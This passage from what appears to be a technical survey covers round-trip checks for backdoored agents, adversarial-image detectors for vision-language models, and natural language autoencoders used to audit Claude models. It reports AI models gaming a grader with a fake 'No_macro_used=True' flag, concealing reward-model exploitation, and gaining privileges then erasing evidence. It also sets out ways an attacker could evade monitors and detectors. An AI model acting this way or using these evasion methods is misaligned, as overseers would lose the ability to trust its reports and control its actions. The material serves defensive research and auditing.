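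Standard measures of text similarity between the reconstructed and real instructions could barely separate attacks from honest behaviour, because the two instructions often differed by only a word or two. A language model did better, especially when it had to explain its decision. In one test, requiring explanations cut false positives from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%. The remaining false positives included a reconstruction with "within my price range" in place of the user's "below $40.00".

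Details that the user leaves open are a problem again in the online shopping task. The backdoor makes the agent buy Adidas whenever the user asks for sneakers. A clean agent also has to pick a brand, so a single purchase of Adidas sneakers is consistent with the instruction whether or not the agent has a backdoor. ReAgent sometimes detected the attack because the user had never mentioned Adidas. The same reasoning would count against a clean agent's choice of brand, which may be why false positives were highest in this task.

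Li and colleagues argue for this dilemma but did not test it against an informed attacker. Their backdoors followed published designs, and none was designed to evade ReAgent. The attacker controls the agent's training, and the agent does both the regenerating and the comparing. An attacker could therefore train it to write thoughts that make the harmful action sound like part of the job, or to reconstruct the user's instruction correctly whatever the thoughts contain. Using a separate, trusted model for the two checks would prevent the second trick but not the first. The instruction check also comes after the task has finished, when the agent may already have deleted the files.

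ReAgent reconstructs the instruction from what the agent wrote about its actions, not from the actions themselves. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) similarly reconstructs the question put to a chatbot from the model's written reasoning, to help decide when the model should decline to answer. No published test seems to infer an agent's instruction from its actions alone and use the result to catch manipulation. Such a test would not rely on the agent's own account, but it would face all the ambiguity that Berkovitch and colleagues measured.

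*PlanGuard* (2026) compares the agent's actions with a list of expected actions, without inferring the instruction. A separate planner writes this list. It receives only the user's instruction and a list of the available tools, so malicious text in a web page or document cannot reach it. The system intercepts each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any use of a tool that the plan does not include. If the tool is right but the details differ, a language model checks whether the difference is harmless, such as "last_week" in place of "lastweek". This can stop an action before it does damage, which ReAgent's check on the instruction cannot. But the planner has to predict the actions without access to what the agent will find along the way, so the system may block an agent that has not been manipulated but needs an unexpected tool. The model that checks the details also reads the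 agent's stated reasons, which malicious text may have shaped.

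## Captioning an image and drawing it again, 2024–2026

Round-trip checks can also test image captions, using a text-to-image model to regenerate the picture from the caption. Vision-language models, which answer in words about an image, are still easy to mislead. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered the descriptions from four open models in at least 93% of attempts by changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range. Forcing a particular, unrelated description was much harder, with success rates of 2% to 41% under the same pixel limit. In one successful case, a model described a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance.

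Fares and colleagues introduced MirrorCheck in 2024 and later revised it. It would draw an ambulance from that description and compare the drawing with the photograph of the tank.

### How MirrorCheck works

The protected vision-language model is the forward model, and its caption is the intermediate. The regenerator, usually Stable Diffusion, draws a picture x′ from the caption. An image encoder E then embeds the photograph x and the picture x′, and the check flags x if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is below a threshold.

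None of these models needs extra training. The check uses only the protected model's output, so it could also work with a commercial model whose parameters are secret. For an image classifier, the predicted class replaces the caption.

Most of the encoders are versions of CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption nearby embeddings. CLIP could therefore compare the photograph with the caption directly, without a drawing. Fares and colleagues decided against this because such models tend to treat a sentence as a bag of words, and often miss who is doing what or where things are. When they tried it, the direct comparison was only 51% to 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

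The way the attacks work may be another reason for this poor result. AttackVLM, the most common attack in these tests, starts by drawing a picture from the target caption. It then alters the photograph until an encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as that picture. A similar encoder will therefore also match the altered photograph to the false caption.

Comparing two images doesn't remove this danger. In tests on the captioner UniDiffuser, one CLIP encoder gave clean images an average similarity of 0.750 to their redrawn versions and attacked images 0.807. Its detection accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing, while four other CLIP encoders reached 87% to 92% on the same attack. The attack had probably used the failing encoder or a closely related one. Averaging the scores of several encoders reduces the effect of one compromised encoder. Drawing a picture doesn't fully solve the bag-of-words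 problem either, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder and may draw much the same scene for "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog".

A randomized version of MirrorCheck makes the comparator harder to predict. For each input, it randomly picks one of several image generators and between one and ten encoders, then adds a little fresh random noise to the encoders' parameters. MagNet chose its autoencoder at random for the same reason, but Carlini and Wagner defeated it by attacking many autoencoders at once.

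### Deciding on one photograph

With UniDiffuser as the captioner, one random encoder and the smallest amount of noise, clean photographs scored 0.721 on average and photographs attacked with AttackVLM scored 0.502. A threshold of 0.61, about halfway between them, would pass a typical clean photograph and flag a typical attacked one. In this setting, MirrorCheck classified 91.3% of images correctly.

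The scores of clean and attacked images overlap widely, which the averages don't show. With one fixed encoder, clean images scored from 0.241 to 0.931 and attacked images from 0.118 to 0.872. Some clean images therefore looked far more suspicious than the average attacked image, which scored 0.414.

A threshold also works only for the encoder it was set for. With another CLIP encoder, clean images averaged 0.818 and attacked images 0.628, so an attacked image with an average score would pass a threshold of 0.61. Fares and colleagues recommend recalibrating for the models in use. A system that picks its encoders at random would need a separate threshold for each combination, or scores adjusted to a common scale.

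### Accuracy by model

The main experiments used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images for each attack. The table gives accuracy on seven vision-language models, with the best result among ten other detectors for comparison. The attacks in the first five rows differ from those in the last two.

| Protected model | Attack | MirrorCheck, fixed | MirrorCheck, randomized | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
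| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM | 96% | 95% | 84% |
| BLIP | AttackVLM | 90% | 93% | 81% |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM | 93% | 94% | 86% |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM | 79% | 90% | 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM | 66% | 67% | 85% |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 81% | 81% | 87% |

MirrorCheck did best on models designed to write short captions. Its lead there is probably a little overstated, because the figures for the randomized version mostly match the best of 15 combinations of encoder count and noise level, and a defender would have to choose one combination in advance.

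The weakest result was on MiniGPT-4, where clean images scored 0.651 and attacked images 0.568, a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.22 for UniDiffuser. Even without an attack, pictures drawn from MiniGPT-4's descriptions resembled the originals less than those drawn from UniDiffuser's captions. Long descriptions may be part of the reason, since Stable Diffusion uses only the first 77 tokens of a prompt. Many of the attacks may also have left MiniGPT-4's description roughly true, in which case there was no false caption to detect. Fares and colleagues do not report how many attacks succeeded, so the undetected rate cannot be calculated.

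Attack-MMFM is untargeted, meaning it doesn't steer the caption toward a chosen target, so an image generated from the wrong caption may still resemble the original. This can't fully explain the results on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, because the check was 95% to 98% accurate against a different untargeted attack on BLIP-2.

AttackVLM drew its target captions at random from a large collection, so they usually had nothing to do with the photograph. This makes detection easier than it would be if the target were close to the truth, such as "an ambulance" for a fire engine.

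The process takes about 15 seconds per image on a single high-end graphics card: 0.2 seconds for the caption, 5 for the drawing and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues say that cutting the generator's steps from 50 to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds, with slightly worse detection. Drawing took only a third of the original time, so they must have made the comparison faster as well.

### An informed attack that was easier to catch

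Fares and colleagues also tested the randomized version against an attacker who knew everything except the random choices. The attack searches for a perturbation δ within the budget that minimises

- L(x + δ) + λ · E[1 − S̄(x + δ, x′)]

L is low when the model produces the attacker's caption, S̄ is the average similarity over all the encoders, and x′ is the picture drawn from the model's current caption. E averages over the randomness in the generators and encoders, as in EOT, and λ sets the balance between fooling the model and passing the check.

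The caption hinders this search because it is made of separate words, which cannot change gradually as the pixels change. The researchers therefore trained a small network, the adapter, on 34,000 clean images to convert UniDiffuser's internal caption features directly into Stable Diffusion's prompt representation. During the attack, the generator draws the image from the actual caption, and only the gradient calculation goes through the adapter, as in BPDA.

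They ran this attack on ten pairs of images and target captions, using 100 steps for each pair and changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. At the highest noise level, accuracy rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. With seven or more encoders, it was above 98% at every noise level.

Yet the same check, with seven or ten encoders, had been only 91% to 92% accurate against the basic version of AttackVLM, whose designers knew nothing about the check. An informed attacker can ignore the check and run the ordinary attack, so a well-made adaptive attack should not be easier to detect. Evaluators treat such a result as a sign that the attack's search may have failed. The difference could also be chance, because the sample was only ten pairs. Even if the check detected all ten attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

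The search could have gone wrong in several places. The adapter was trained only on clean images and may give poor gradients on attacked ones. The gradient also has to pass through an image generator, and researchers needed several attempts to compute such gradients correctly for diffusion purifiers. A hundred steps may be too few for an attack that must average over so many random choices.

An attacker with a fixed target caption t* could avoid most of these problems. Once the model outputs t*, the drawing depends only on t* and the generator's random numbers. The attacker can therefore draw many pictures from t* in advance and work out their average embedding mⱼ for each encoder Eⱼ. The search then minimises

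- L(x + δ) − λ · (1/N) Σⱼ cos(Eⱼ(x + δ), mⱼ)

This formula contains no generator or adapter, so the part of the search that targets the check needs only ordinary gradients through the encoders. AttackVLM already does something close to this with a single encoder, which would explain why one of the encoders rated its images as better matches than clean photographs. It is still unknown whether one small perturbation could work against ten encoders and the captioner at once. The margin guarantee can't settle the question, because ordinary CLIP encoders lack a useful bound.

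A convincing test would run such an attack on hundreds of images and include the usual checks for a weak search, such as rerunning it with more steps and a larger budget. It would also let the attacker resubmit failed images, and report how often the attack goes undetected at a low false positive rate.

### The second adaptive attack

The appendix to the same paper describes a different adaptive attack, against which MirrorCheck does much worse. This attack uses the adapter's output both to draw the picture and to compute gradients. Like the simpler attack just described, it also pulls the photograph towards a picture drawn from the target caption. The table shows MirrorCheck's accuracy when the attacker knows all the encoders in use.

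| Encoders in the check | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% |

With one encoder, the check did little or no better than guessing. More encoders helped, and noise usually did too. Hiding encoders from the attacker had a less consistent effect. Keeping a single encoder secret raised accuracy to 90%, but hiding two of five encoders when noise was added gave 80%, lower than hiding none. All the results are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 images per test, so small differences mean little.

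Fares and colleagues describe this as strong robustness, partly because the attack became worse at its main task. Its captions had a similarity of 0.60 to 0.67 with the target captions, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary attack, on a scale where 1 means identical text embeddings. The lower similarity is a real drawback for the attacker, but it doesn't show how many captions still conveyed the attacker's intended meaning. An attacker also needs only one method that works, so the 50% to 85% in this table is a better guide to the check's security than the 98% in the main test.

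No independent team seems to have published an attack aimed at MirrorCheck. Later work mentions it mainly as an earlier method or a point of comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes it among several detectors for vision-language models, and says that researchers often don't evaluate such detectors against the latest attacks.

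### Detectors that don't redraw the image

Much of MirrorCheck's computation goes into generating an image and embedding it. Other detectors check the original image, or slightly altered copies of it, for signs of manipulation.

CIDER, from Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, is designed for images that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. The researchers found that such an image has an embedding unusually close to that of the request, and that removing noise from the image weakens the resemblance. CIDER runs a diffusion denoiser for 350 steps and compares the image with the request every 50 steps. It flags the image if the similarity drops by more than a threshold:

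- cos(E(request), E(x)) − cos(E(request), E(denoised x)) > τ

CIDER detected about 80% of attacked images in the main test and 94% for another attack, and added about one second per image. With CIDER, none of the attacks in the main test succeeded against LLaVA, compared with 60% without it, so the roughly 20% that CIDER missed would apparently have failed anyway. But the test set of 800 pairs combined 160 requests with what seem to be only five attacked images. CIDER also reduced the protected models' scores on ordinary tasks by about 30%, although Xu and colleagues had set the threshold to pass 95% of clean images. They had calibrated it on harmful requests paired with clean photographs, and it may work differently for ordinary questions. They did not test CIDER against an attacker who knew about it.

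*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes Multi-Shield, which protects image classifiers by checking their predictions against CLIP's. CLIP matches each image to one of a set of descriptions, such as "Picture of a parrot", with one description for each class. If the matched class differs from the classifier's prediction, the system gives no answer. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Multi-Shield answered correctly or abstained on 91.8% of attacked images when the attacker didn't know about CLIP's role.

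Villani and colleagues then required the attack to make CLIP agree with the classifier's wrong answer, and this figure fell to 20.4%. On ImageNet, with classifiers already trained to resist attacks, it fell from about 88% to between 17% and 33%. The system abstained on only 0.4% of the adaptively attacked CIFAR-10 images. Nearly all the remaining protection arose because some attacks, which had to work against two models at once, failed to change the classifier's answer. These results matter for MirrorCheck because it relies on the same family of encoders, and CLIP's accuracy was 0% when the researchers attacked it alone.

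*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) instead checks whether a model interprets an image the same way after small changes. It makes ten copies by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking a few pixels, and compares their embeddings with the original's. If the average similarity is high enough, the system accepts the image after 1.9 seconds, barely longer than captioning alone. Otherwise, the vision-language model describes every copy. If the descriptions disagree, a larger language model combines the points they share into a new caption. The full procedure takes 22.9 seconds.

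VALD detected between 91% and 99.9% of attacked images and flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. A false alarm only adds delay, since the user still gets a caption. When 95% of the images were clean, about 57% of the flagged images were attacks. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would mean that about one in 400 flagged images was an attack.

None of the attacks in those tests targeted VALD's detector, but one of them shows what a prepared attacker might achieve. M-Attack includes random crops in its search so that its images still fool the model after cropping. When VALD used only crops, its captions matched human ones no better than the undefended model's did, and both scored 0.36. Blurring alone raised the score to 0.71, close to the 0.72 for clean images. Mixing the changes protects against an attacker who prepares for one of them, but an attacker could use EOT to prepare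 for the whole mixture.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how strongly an image matches 70 general text prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. They then compute 43 numbers from these similarities, including how the similarities spread across categories and how much they shift when the image changes slightly. A small classifier trained on clean and attacked images then uses these numbers to label the image as clean or attacked. The method takes about 30 milliseconds per image.

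The table compares how these detectors fared against different attackers. The measures and attacks differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Detector | Measure | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck, on UniDiffuser | Accuracy | 86–94% | 50–85% in one test, up to 99% in the other |
| Multi-Shield, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | Correct or abstained | 91.8% | 20.4% |
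| Response profiles, CIFAR-10 | Area under the ROC curve | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| CIDER | Attacks caught | 80–94% | Not tested |
| VALD | Attacks caught | 91–99.9% | Not tested |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how their informed attack works, so 0.79 may be too high. Still, one would expect such a drop when an attacker knows about the detector, and it makes MirrorCheck's improvement under attack look more suspicious. The newer *SelfGuard* (2026), which learns to detect malicious requests from deliberately distorted versions of harmless image–text pairs, leaves attacks optimised against the detector to future work.

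### What a redrawn picture can't reveal

A perfect captioner, generator and comparator would still leave some attacks invisible to this check, because it examines only what reaches the caption.

Captions leave out most details. Suppose an attacker makes a model read the number on a speed-limit sign as 80 instead of 30. If the caption says only "a road with a speed-limit sign", the caption and the drawing made from it still match the image, so the check passes even though the model gives the wrong speed limit when asked. Even if the caption included the wrong number, the check might still miss the attack, because two drawings of the same road with different numbers would have similar embeddings.

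MirrorCheck can redraw the image from the model's answer to a question instead of from a caption, but an answer such as "80" or "yes" gives the generator almost nothing to draw. Asking the model for a separate, fuller description solves this only if the attack affects both outputs, and an attack built for one question may leave the description unchanged.

Many attacks on chatbots can work even when the model describes the image correctly. A perturbation to a picture of a panda can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the model still describes the picture as a panda. The generator then draws a panda, and the two pictures match, so comparing them gives no reason to suspect an attack. CIDER can catch some of these attacks because it checks whether the image resembles the request.

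An image and a text that are each innocent can also be harmful in combination. A photograph of a household chemical and the question "How can I put this in someone's drink?" form a dangerous request, but the photograph is genuine and a caption of it is accurate. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, argue that defenses like MirrorCheck fail on such combinations. Their own detector, FlowGuard, runs the model with the text alone, the image alone and both together, and compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. The idea is that the two inputs normally support each other, whereas an attack makes the combined prediction differ from what either would suggest alone. FlowGuard cut attack success from over 90% to under 15% on kinds of attack it had not seen in training.

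Round-trip checks can also miss instructions written visibly in an image. An attack called FigStep puts a harmful request into a picture as ordinary lettering. The pixels contain no hidden perturbation, and "a white page with a numbered list" is a fair caption. A generator can draw a matching page from that caption, but the match doesn't show whether the chatbot will obey the words. Xu and colleagues point out that software for reading text in images can detect this attack, though it fails on hidden perturbations. A defender would need both kinds of check. The text-reading software would also have to distinguish a malicious instruction from a harmless sign or document by its meaning, which comparing pictures cannot do.

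### Clean images that fail

A clean image fails the check whenever the caption or the drawing loses too much of the original. A correct caption for a photograph of a horse in a bathtub may still produce a poor drawing, because the generator's training data contains few such scenes. The generator may put the horse beside the bath or draw an ordinary bathroom. X-rays, circuit diagrams and abstract paintings are also hard to recreate from a sentence. Pages of text are especially hard for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and similar generators, which draw lettering badly.

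Yeon and colleagues report that MirrorCheck and CIDER often make models less useful on harmless but unusual inputs. A hospital that sends mostly X-rays might have its images wrongly rejected much more often than someone who sends holiday photographs. Fares and colleagues took their clean images from standard photograph collections, so their false positive rates probably understate the problem for specialised material.

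Accuracy depends considerably on the generator. With captions from Img2Prompt, the fixed version averaged over five encoders was 83% accurate with Stable Diffusion and 93% with ControlNet. A defender could also generate several pictures for each caption and keep the closest match. This would keep some clean images from being wrongly flagged, but it would also give a false caption more chances to pass.

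Even on ordinary photographs, the fixed version with Stable Diffusion and five encoders flagged about 9% to 22% of clean images, depending on the captioner and attack. These rates result partly from how MirrorCheck sets its threshold. Fares and colleagues found that accuracy improved as the share of clean images rose from 50% to 99.9%, but accuracy on an almost entirely clean set mainly measures how many clean images pass. For UniDiffuser under AttackVLM, the check caught 87% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean images. At those rates, if one image in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 in 1,500 flagged images would be an attack.

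## Explaining a model's internal state by round trip, 2026

Caption checks such as MirrorCheck examine a model's inputs and outputs. In 2026, researchers applied the round trip to a model's internal state. A language model represents each token as an activation, a vector of thousands of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer before predicting the next token. An activation can contain information that never appears in the model's answer or written reasoning, so an overseer who reads only the text will miss it.

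*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Its instructions were to complete a programming task without macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable at the top of the script, "No_macro_used=True". Its output contained no reasoning about a grader, but descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead one. Safety tests raise a similar worry, because a model might behave well only because it recognises the test, and never mention this.

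Older tools for interpreting activations have drawbacks. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary, but someone then has to work out what each entry means. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation in words, but training it requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used reconstruction to score free-form descriptions instead, and call the resulting pair of models a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its parts correspond to those of the image checks:

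| | MirrorCheck | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A photograph | An activation |
| Forward model | The captioner | The verbalizer |
| Intermediate | A caption | An explanation |
| Regenerator | An image generator | The reconstructor |
| Comparator | Cosine similarity of embeddings | Squared distance |
| A mismatch counts against | The photograph | The explanation |

The important change is in the last row. An NLA's input comes straight from the model under study, so nobody suspects it of being fake, and a mismatch means the explanation is poor. There is no threshold or flag, and the score serves mainly to train the two models, as cycle consistency did in CycleGAN.

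### From activation to words and back

Both parts start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to understand. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total.

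The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It receives z inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map with an added constant then converts the reconstructor's activation at the final token into the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor has no access to h or to the text that produced h.

Plain copies train badly because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage by listing the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Opus 4.5 read the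 passages but not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might be computing.

The main training then reduces the average reconstruction error:

- L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(h)

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and the researchers scale every activation to length 1. For each batch of activations, the verbalizer writes explanations and both models update in parallel:

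- The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as the correct outputs.
- The verbalizer takes a reinforcement-learning step, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as its reward.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through discrete words, as with MirrorCheck's captions. One common method samples several explanations of the same activation and compares their rewards. If four explanations give reconstruction errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.18, the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

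A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unnatural text. It uses the KL divergence, as MagNet's detectors do, to measure how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses the verbalizer from the end of the warm start as the reference and gives the penalty a weight of 0.01.

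### Fraction of variance explained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

- FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average.

For example, the two activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an average of (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.44, 0.90) for the second, the squared errors are about 0.08 and 0.20. Their average is 0.14, so the FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72.

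The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After the main training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

FVE weights information by how much it moves the vector, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of an explanation is true, or that it covers 70% of what an overseer would want to know. As *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* points out, repeating the last word of the text helps reconstruction a great deal but tells the reader nothing new, whereas a model's suspicion that it is being tested may take up only a small part of the vector. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer that only copied recent words could therefore get a respectable score.

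### An independent version

Chalnev developed nearly the same method independently, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, using Qwen3-8B. The reconstructed activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals. In a pool of 1,000 activations, the reconstruction was closest to its own original 95.7% of the time.

The descriptions were much less accurate than that figure suggests. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a single property from an activation. At the last token, a probe identified a text's sentiment 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the description. Chalnev concluded that the training rewards text for putting the reconstructor into a state similar to the original, whether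 or not the text describes that state well.

### Tracing a fault to its training data

The clearest success came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the explanations referred to Russian at tokens before the apparent cue, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne".

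The researchers examined five conversations in which the model switched languages, each time to a different one. In all five, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any others. This suggested the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The examples exist whether or not the explanations are accurate, so finding them is much better evidence than an explanation that merely sounds plausible.

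In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. This was supported by a separate method that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy and not as a plan to deceive.

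### Signs of unspoken test awareness

To look for unspoken awareness of being tested, the researchers had a language model grade the explanations for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses. They marked a response as aware if even one explanation referred to a test or benchmark. This rule is sensitive to rare errors. If 1 in 1,000 explanations contained a false reference, about 5% of responses would be marked as aware.

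The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% for conversations with real users of Claude.ai. It was 4% for a sample of 50 real coding sessions, but both marked sessions were about designing evaluations.

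Nobody can directly observe what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measured rate moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within the noise. This test is ambiguous because rewriting an exam question as a casual request also removes the signs of an exam from the text, and the verbalizer may only be describing the text. A second test avoids most of this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. The researchers added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it.

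The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In one simulation, where the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that it could blackmail him, the measured rate was lower than the rate of openly stated suspicion. The 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short stretch where the model voiced its suspicion, and even explanations of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of it. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

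### The auditing benchmark

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. Its training documents described a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors, not just list its odd habits.

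Agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without an NLA they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that referred to known reward-model biases. The NLA was never trained on the fictitious documents, but it started as a copy of the altered model and inherited whatever that model had learned from them.

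This is an improvement, but about seven in eight audits still failed. The result also depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers used one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed individual biases but not the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose. When agents could search the documents that contained the fictitious study, searching alone worked well and adding the NLA did not help.

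### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

If an explanation captures something the model uses, changing the explanation should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and explanations at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote one of these explanations, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to adjust the model's activation at the line break:

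- Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)
- h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

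Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. This objection applies less to another experiment, in which the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and adjusted the activation in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random adjustment, although the edit had not introduced any odd numbers. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

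### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text. One explanation of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

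A reader can check an explanation's claims about the text against the text, but can't check its claims about the target model's reasoning that way. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it may add its own inferences. For example, if it can guess a maths problem from the activation, it may solve the problem while writing the explanation. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the target model had already solved it.

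Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective does not require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests do not rule out explanations that are readable but false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports nearly normal reconstruction from an NLA whose statements were almost all implausible. The rate of false claims about the text also stayed roughly level during training, even as reconstruction improved.

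### Later audits and new versions

Anthropic continued to use NLAs in its audits. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. For Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found explanations about a grader when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model calls its evidence of unspoken grader awareness preliminary and judges that reasoning about grading had only modest effects on behaviour.

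Compute limits how much an audit can cover. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation could take about 5 million tokens of output. One remedy is to reduce the verbalizer's reward slightly for each token it writes. In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, this penalty shortened explanations by 28% with almost no change in FVE, and a penalty twice as large shortened them by about 40% and lowered FVE by 0.015. Much of the usual text therefore seems unnecessary for reconstruction. With the heaviest penalty, explanations often shrank to the last few words of the input.

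Training a new NLA for every version of a model would also be expensive. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found that an existing NLA usually still worked after light additional training of the target model, but became unusable for a version of Qwen2.5 extensively retrained on code. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested reuse on twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Explanations from the original models' NLAs named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

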